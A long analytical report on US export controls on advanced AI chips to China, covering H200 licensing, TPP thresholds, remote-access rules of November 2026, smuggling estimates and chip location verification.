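This supports the government's view that its leading AI companies can do without American capital, but it does not show that the Manus decision caused the increase. DeepSeek had released a new generation of models in 2026, and demand for its shares jumped after the latest release. Some of its investors also have reasons to buy that would not apply to most start-ups. Tencent sells cloud services and wants to work closely with a leading developer, and a state telecommunications company may be following national policy.

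A young start-up depends more on investors who need to sell their shares within about ten years. Suppose a fund can buy a tenth of a start-up for $10 million and expects a one-in-five chance that the company will sell for $1 billion. On average, the fund would get back $20 million. If losing American buyers cuts that chance to one in ten, the average falls to $10 million, and the fund would only recover its stake after years of risk. It will then offer less money or not invest. Investors in China also often require founders to buy back their shares if the company does not list by an agreed date, so a delay at the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) could leave a founder with a large debt.

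China can offset some of this by providing state money and approving more listings at home. But founders would then depend on officials for their funding and for the chance to repay their investors. If some start their companies abroad instead, those companies will not appear in the statistics on Chinese AI, so even a record funding total could hide the loss.

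## How the United States licenses AI chips

DeepSeek has raised more money than it first asked for, but it can't freely spend the money on the best accelerators. Anyone who wants to ship an Nvidia H200 to China needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, even though TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. BIS has changed the conditions repeatedly since October 2022. American officials disagree about whether to deny China such chips or sell it enough to keep it dependent.

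### Why American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Each step in making an advanced accelerator depends on only a few companies. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, using software from a small group of suppliers led by the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC makes the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. TSMC's newest production lines need lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds, and other equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Almost every advanced chip is therefore made partly with American technology.

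American export law normally covers goods that are in the United States, come from there or contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends it to some goods made entirely abroad. The rule covers an accelerator that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer if the chip is powerful enough to be controlled and was made using listed American technology or software, or equipment derived from it. TSMC then needs an American licence to send the chip from Taiwan to China, even if no American company has any part in the sale.

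The rule can also apply to much simpler products when the buyer is on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a case against Bosch, the German engineering company. Between 2020 and 2024, Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and car software from outside the United States without an American licence. Bosch reported the sales itself and agreed in June 2026 to pay a penalty of about $36 million.

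In December 2024 BIS tightened controls on the inputs that Chinese chipmakers buy abroad. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that the new rule controlled high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and brought additional foreign-made goods under American law. The rule matters to Huawei because an accelerator needs fast memory as well as a fast processor, and the leading memory suppliers are in South Korea.

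A contract manufacturer such as TSMC may not know who will end up with a chip. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a processor that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese company. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced new checks for chip factories and the companies that package chips. These businesses must now presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data centre chip, unless they can show otherwise.

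The foreign direct product rule works well against companies that want to keep buying American equipment or selling to American customers, but it is much weaker inside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could breach American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning might deter a data centre in Malaysia, but BIS has little power over one in Guizhou. The rule would not cover a chip made entirely with Chinese technology.

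### How the rules measure a chip

The main test is a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits used for each number in the calculation. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one but takes longer to process. The legal definition counts combined multiply-and-add steps and doubles the total, which gives the same result as counting each multiplication and addition separately.

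By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations, and 1,979 × 8 also gives about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from getting a lower score by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's data sheet also lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Using that speed would double the TPP to almost 32,000. The rules count only the speed without this shortcut, so the correct TPP is 15,800.

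The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores far lower:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Under the rules of October 2023, any data centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The H200 has more than three times that score and the H20 about half of it. A smaller chip can also need a licence if it packs a lot of performance into a small area. Otherwise a buyer could avoid the licence requirement by linking many small chips that each score below 4,800.

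Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimetres. The H20's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Nvidia had kept the chip just below two limits. It would have needed a licence if its TPP had been at least 2,400 at the same density, or if its density had been at least 3.2 at the same TPP.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Sale to China under the January 2026 rule |
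|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 thresholds, but BIS required a licence in April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The last column describes the review an export from the United States gets if the applicant meets all the conditions. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts by assuming that it will refuse a licence. In a case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without that assumption.

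### Why the rules also count memory bandwidth

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but a chip running a language model often spends most of its time waiting for data. To produce each token, it has to read the model's weights from memory. Memory bandwidth is how fast it can read them.

A model with 30 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, has 30 gigabytes of weights. An H20 reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it needs 7.5 milliseconds to read the weights once. The calculation takes about 60 billion operations, which the H20 can finish in 0.2 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle about 97 per cent of the time.

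Memory bandwidth limits the H20 to about 133 tokens per second for a single user. The H100 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) but slower memory, so it would reach only about 112. A chip with a low TPP can therefore be better at single-user inference than one with a much higher TPP.

A real service answers many users at once, and each time the chip reads the weights, it uses them for all of those users. In this example, the H20's arithmetic units would become the bottleneck at about 37 users, and beyond several dozen the H100 would be much faster. But long conversations add data that the chip must read separately for each user, so bandwidth still matters, especially now that reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer.

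Under the January 2026 rule, a chip can get a case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are just above the scores of the MI325X, which the rule names along with the H200. A designer can't avoid the bandwidth limit by moving memory chips to another part of the circuit board, because the rule counts their bandwidth too.

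### From the first controls to the H20 ban

BIS introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. At first, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which calculated as fast as its leading chips but had slower connections, so they did not need a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

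The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection speed from the test and adding performance density. It also extended the controls to many other countries through which chips could reach China. Companies had complained that the first rules were too complex and had come too suddenly. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Nvidia's sales of slower chips between the two rules also gave those buyers a chance to stockpile.

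The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen close allies would have had easy access, while most other countries would have had a quota. The standard quota was a combined TPP of 790 million up to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025.

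Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, and in the meantime companies were unsure which parts still mattered.

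In 2025 the government changed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip quickly and without publishing a rule. In April it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and components it could no longer use. In July the company said that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were questioning Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

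### The H200 licences of 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses, the government would take 25 per cent this time. On 13 January 2026 BIS released the rule that carries out the policy, and the rule took effect two days later.

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States. To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to show or certify that:

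- exports won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users
- the total computing power of that chip model sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received since its launch
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no banned party will use them remotely
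- the buyer screens its customers and has described its physical security, and the exporter has listed any remote users from China and seven other places
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment in the United States

The cap could allow large sales. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. The cap rises with total sales to American customers since launch, so it will almost stop growing once they move on to newer chips.

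The condition about factory capacity could prove stricter. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, with closely related processes. Nvidia could easily certify chips it already had in stock, but it would be harder to show that new H200s for China had not taken capacity from Blackwells. The effect of the condition depends largely on how closely BIS examines these certificates. After delivery, American officials can visit a Chinese data centre only if China's commerce ministry cooperates.

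Another condition requires any buyer or user of the chips that offers computing as a service to promise not to pass on model weights trained on those chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on licensed H200s. This is an unusual attempt to control a model through the hardware, and it would be difficult to enforce once the weights were public.

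Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that a shipment to China from a country other than the United States still faces a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China. At the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the government raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is a safer way to collect Trump's 25 per cent.

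Sales of the H200 to China were slow to start. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) notes that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already said China was rejecting the chip. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

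*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing had begun to let in limited numbers of the chips, starting with deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. By then, the US and Chinese governments were both deciding on shipments case by case.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, about half of what it earned from the H20 in the quarter when the government restricted that chip. It then announced that it had stopped these shipments. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that Nvidia left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast. The January rule was still in force, so a change in the published rules did not cause the halt.

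Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also resigned that month and returned after 11 days. He then faced questions in Congress about export controls and other matters, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement between Washington and Beijing.

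### Chinese buyers in other countries

A Chinese company might try to avoid the controls by buying the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. Since 17 November 2023, the rules have required a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries, including China, that are under an American arms embargo.

The Diffusion Rule moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licensing system, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then said it would not enforce. Some companies therefore asked whether they still needed a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, BIS said that they did. It allowed genuine data centre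 operators that were otherwise following the rules to keep using the chips they had.

The January rule did not relax the policy for these subsidiaries. ByteDance can get a case-by-case review for H200s in Beijing, but its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. James reported that each approved Chinese company was understood to have an American allowance of up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, but BIS can still approve an application despite the presumption, so the report may be right. If it is, the actual licences are more generous than the published policy.

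The May guidance covers buying chips. A Chinese company could still rent them from someone else's data centre. BIS did not restrict such rentals until November 2026.

### The suspended affiliates rule

BIS also keeps chips and other goods from particular companies by putting those companies on the Entity List. Before September 2025, the list's restrictions did not automatically apply to a listed company's subsidiaries. The affiliates rule, published that month, extended them to any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a firm and another owned 25 per cent, the rule covered that firm.

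The rule extending end-user controls to affiliates was in force for less than six weeks. China announced broad controls on rare earths in October 2025, and the two governments then agreed to a truce in which each suspended some of its measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, after which it was to return automatically.

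The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the expanded controls again, until 10 January 2027. On 9 November, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods suggest that each government wants to be able to restore its measures at the same time as the other if the talks fail.

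The suspension makes little difference to purchases of H200s, since every Chinese buyer needs a licence for those. It matters more for less advanced goods, such as older chipmaking equipment and spare parts, which an unlisted subsidiary can often buy without a licence. When BIS introduced the rule, Kessler said it would close a loophole that had undermined American security, but his agency has since left the loophole open for more than a year in return for Chinese concessions.

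### Denying chips or selling them

BIS made the case for denying licences in its 2023 rule, arguing that China wanted advanced chips to train AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. It listed weapons of mass destruction and surveillance among the possible uses. Selling only to civilian companies offers little protection if the Chinese government can later use their models or data centres. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

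Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips that future models would need. Many members of Congress from both parties also favour denying China those chips. Amodei has a commercial interest in the question because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, as does Huang, whose company sells chips.

Supporters of selling AI chips to China believe it will eventually make good chips itself. They argue that a ban gives Huawei a protected market and the revenue to improve its products, while Nvidia loses money it could spend on research. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips. Moving to Huawei's system takes time and causes errors, so developers already using Nvidia's chips are likely to keep buying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said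 in 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

Sacks and Huang have made similar arguments. Kessler said in January 2026 that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Trump gave more domestic reasons, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* summarises as jobs, manufacturing and benefits for taxpayers.

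The two sides mainly disagree about whether an H200 sold to China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's supply. If Huawei can sell every accelerator it makes, H200 imports give China more compute without reducing Huawei's sales. H200 sales would hold Huawei back only if Chinese factories could make more chips than customers wanted, or if customers turned Huawei down in the hope of getting an H200. Chinese developers are still short of advanced chips, so for now most imports probably add to China's compute.

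Beijing can also prevent the dependence that the sellers hope for. It can approve H200 imports case by case, letting in enough to help its leading developers while reserving most of the market for Chinese suppliers. Sacks said in December 2025, within days of Trump's announcement, that China had figured out the American strategy.

Selling only older chips limits the benefit to China only partly. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, but a buyer can make up the difference with more chips, electricity and space. If a company put 100,000 H200s, the highest figure James gives for one company's allowance, into one data centre and ran them at 40 per cent of their top speed, it would need about 23 hours to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. Newer models need far more, and developers use most of their compute for experiments and inference, but that allowance would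 still be a large addition for almost any Chinese developer.

Dependence also gives a supplier less leverage with chips than with an online service. Anthropic can close a customer's account at once, but an H200 already in Shanghai will keep working for years after the United States blocks further sales. A threat to cut off sales therefore affects only future purchases, replacements and support. A Chinese company that expects a cutoff can stockpile chips and use them while it moves its software to Huawei's.

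Changes in policy have made it harder for the United States either to deny China compute or to keep China dependent on American chips. The first strategy requires controls that last long enough for the shortage to matter, and the second requires a supplier that Chinese companies can plan around. The United States has met neither requirement since April 2025. Chinese customers learned from the H20 ban that Washington could stop sales of a legal product within days, which gave them a reason to avoid becoming dependent on Nvidia. The later decision to sell the much stronger H200 gave up part of what the ban was meant to achieve.

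## Renting chips abroad and the American rule of November 2026

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could lawfully rent one in another country. The chip stayed in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, while engineers in Beijing used it over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for large arrangements of this kind. Smuggling chips into China is a separate problem and was already a crime.

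### Why renting was legal

American export law covers goods, software and technology that move to another country or another user. A customer who rents computing capacity over a network does not hold the chip or receive any controlled code. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling such capacity was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

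AI made this gap more important because a Chinese developer could do all its training abroad and download the finished model before the rental ended.

In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training was allowed. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. However, Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, so data centre operators can't assume their old contracts are safe.

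### Megaspeed

The best-known company in this business is Megaspeed International of Singapore. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, it used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. In October 2025, *The New York Times* put its purchases at about $2 billion. At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, that would buy about 50,000 chips.

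CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local police in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to American authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations. Renting out chips was generally legal at the time, so the investigation does not show that Megaspeed's basic business broke the law. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign that Megaspeed's chips had been diverted.

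The case became a political issue in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia during a board investigation into his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that unnamed American officials have alleged espionage, which Beijing denies. Huang's ties matter for export control if they affected Nvidia's sales or its checks on a customer. That was still unresolved on 22 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to know who at Nvidia had been aware of possible compliance failures.

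### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication three days later, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It has two main licence requirements, one based on the chips' destination country and the other on who will use them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

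Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement if the shipments are reported. Morrison Foerster says the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must report them, while Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes monthly reports by the exempt companies. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local competitors, which need a licence for the same chips in the same city.

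The other requirement applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to one that gives Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The requirement also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000:

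12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

The limit of 760 chips is tiny compared with Megaspeed's business, but it leaves Chinese companies enough rented compute to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which drew wide attention at the end of 2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At the same efficiency, 760 H100s would need about 153 days. A frontier model of late 2026 would need far more compute than the rule allows.

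Operators can't get around the limit by splitting one computing system among several buildings, because data centres that share resources and balance work as a unified whole count as one. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain controlled American chips, however small the chips' share of the server's value.

| Chips outside the United States | Main effect of the new rule |
|---|---|
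| A Malaysian company buys chips in Malaysia to serve local customers | Licence needed because of the country |
| An American cloud company installs chips in Malaysia and has no Chinese customers | No licence under the country requirement if the shipments are reported |
| The same American company rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | Licence needed because of the customer |
| A data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | Licence needed because of the customer |
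| A data centre in Japan rents 100 H200s to Chinese customers in total | Below the limit |
| A data centre in Japan runs a Chinese online shop's product recommendations | Exempt from the data centre requirement |

A data centre may also need a licence after it has received its chips. For example, a Singaporean operator that starts with European customers must apply before renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese ones. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying the next generation of chips.

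These duties require suppliers and operators to investigate who owns and controls their customers. They also have to know what customers use the chips for, because recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. BIS argues that such systems pose less danger to national security. But the same accelerator can rank videos or train a language model, and a shipping record can't show which.

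BIS will review data centre applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company faces if it wants to buy H200s for its own subsidiary in Malaysia. The difference makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a tenant but can't take back chips it has sold. Under case-by-case review, large rentals can continue, but the American government will decide which ones.

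The rule regulates exported chips and leaves BIS's old position on computing services partly in place, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. In that case, American authorities can at least investigate the provider directly.

### Chinese chip designers and TSMC

A Chinese company can also design its own accelerator and have TSMC make it. Before November, a chip factory could overcome the presumption that a processor made with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology is a controlled AI chip in three ways. The designer could have approval or authorisation from the American government, the factory could verify the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

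The South Korean technology newspaper ETNews explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) that the November rule leaves chip designers from China, other countries of concern and the five newly restricted countries with only the approval route, so a factory can no longer clear their chips by counting transistors. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through companies set up elsewhere in Asia.

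It could also affect designers of phone or car processors that are much too weak to train a large model. TSMC and Samsung may lose some of these customers or have to apply for licences on their behalf. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and ETNews reports concern that they will lose business too.

### Why Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts its own rules and then asks the Treasury and State Departments and the National Security Council to comment. But BIS announced that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the council. Bessent had complained that Treasury and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had obstructed them.

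Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end" and that the White House had forced it to publish. The announcement supports him, since in it Commerce said that others wrote the rule, which agencies rarely do. But days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the department was completing a rule, which could help it answer its critics. Both accounts could be true if Commerce drafted a rule and then lost control of it.

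The dispute matters for enforcement because BIS still has to issue the licences. Treasury can write a strict rule, but Commerce officials will see most applications, and case-by-case review gives them a lot of discretion. Senator John Kennedy has called for Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to answer questions about how the department has enforced chip controls.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many accelerators smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated that the total through the end of 2025 was roughly 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a middle estimate of about 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more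 than one.

The two estimates cover different periods and use different units, so the higher figure doesn't prove that smuggling grew. The ranges are wide because researchers have to combine export data, prices, court papers and reports from Chinese sellers, and some shipments may appear in several of these sources.

Prosecutors have proved much less smuggling than these estimates imply. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that Chinese companies could buy H200s, the Justice Department revealed that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, or 3 per cent of the middle estimate for 2024.

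A larger case has not yet produced a comparable finding. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went there within a few weeks in spring 2025. The company was not charged. A Chinese national also faces charges over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held the standard eight accelerators, there were about 7,300 in total.

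Some Nvidia chips have reached Chinese universities that the United States had blacklisted, according to records described in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). A purchase record doesn't necessarily show who broke the law, since a chip may pass through several sellers before it reaches a university.

### Checking where a chip is

BIS has few inspectors abroad, so some members of Congress want advanced chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require such a mechanism on chips before they are exported. Companies would have to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place.

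The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, described one method for checking a chip's location in 2024. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes to arrive sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark.

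Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after four milliseconds:

maximum distance = 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would be no more than 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. Slow equipment or a roundabout cable can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. The method is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one Malaysian warehouse from another.

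In August 2025 Nvidia objected to proposals for built-in tracking and for kill switches that can shut down a chip remotely. It argued that hidden controls would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The objection is much stronger against kill switches, because a location check doesn't need the power to disable a chip or read a customer's data. But any added feature can contain security flaws, and customers may not believe assurances about what it can do. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, citing the American tracking proposals. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

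Some chips already in use could gain the function through a software update, but their owners would have to install it. A chip that is broken, switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, so inspectors would still need to find out why. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help data centre operators confirm where their chips were. Smugglers have no reason to turn it on, though it can help honest operators find stolen equipment.

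Location checks would also not have prevented remote access. A check would have correctly located a chip in a Malaysian data centre even while the chip was training a model for a company in Hangzhou. To control rentals, officials need reliable information about the customer, which distance measurements cannot provide.

### Pressure on host countries

The five countries have good commercial reasons to host data centres, which bring investment and construction work. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system. Individual companies could be placed on the Entity List.

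Malaysia and Singapore began to act before the rule. In July 2025 Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, in a case involving about $390 million. Its government has said it isn't obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but won't let companies use Singapore to evade them by deception. A fraud charge lets it punish someone for lying to a supplier without enforcing American law. Both countries have since stepped up their investigations, and Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

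The licence requirement could still slow down legitimate projects. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in China, predicts delays to data centres in Southeast Asia and Latin America. Global Times is state-run, but the prediction is reasonable, since a developer can't easily borrow for a building if it doesn't know whether it will get the chips. Such delays also make Huawei's accelerators more attractive to operators that can't get a quick answer from Washington.

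### Beijing's and Nvidia's responses

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the measures undermined market rules and disrupted chip supply chains, and it threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China and the United States had extended parts of their trade truce eight days earlier. Trump and Xi Jinping met the week the rule was released, but it still took effect on 19 November.

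Also on 17 November, Nvidia announced a halt to licensed sales in China of its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200, although the new rule didn't require this. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia's board set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls the same day.

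Pressure from the US government and China's limits on H200 imports are both plausible reasons for the halt. California authorities have also subpoenaed the company over whether China obtained advanced chips or confidential information.

Chinese companies lost a source of new H200s in the same week that large foreign rentals became subject to American approval. Chen expects the H20s and H200s already in China to sustain current operations for six to twelve months, and expects more serious trouble when developers need larger clusters for their next flagship models. The shortage also makes smuggling more profitable, because a buyer who can neither import a chip nor rent one abroad will pay more for one already in China.

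## What the chip controls have done to Chinese AI

China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, yet its best models are usually less than a year behind the American ones. The chip controls explain much of the shortage of compute. Their effect on the models is much less certain, because Chinese developers have kept using foreign chips that they bought early, rented abroad or got from smugglers. They have also learned to train good models with fewer chips.

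### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production, and the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself.

Counting chips by owner gives China a smaller share. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies did. That count covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought. Smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers may account for part of the difference.

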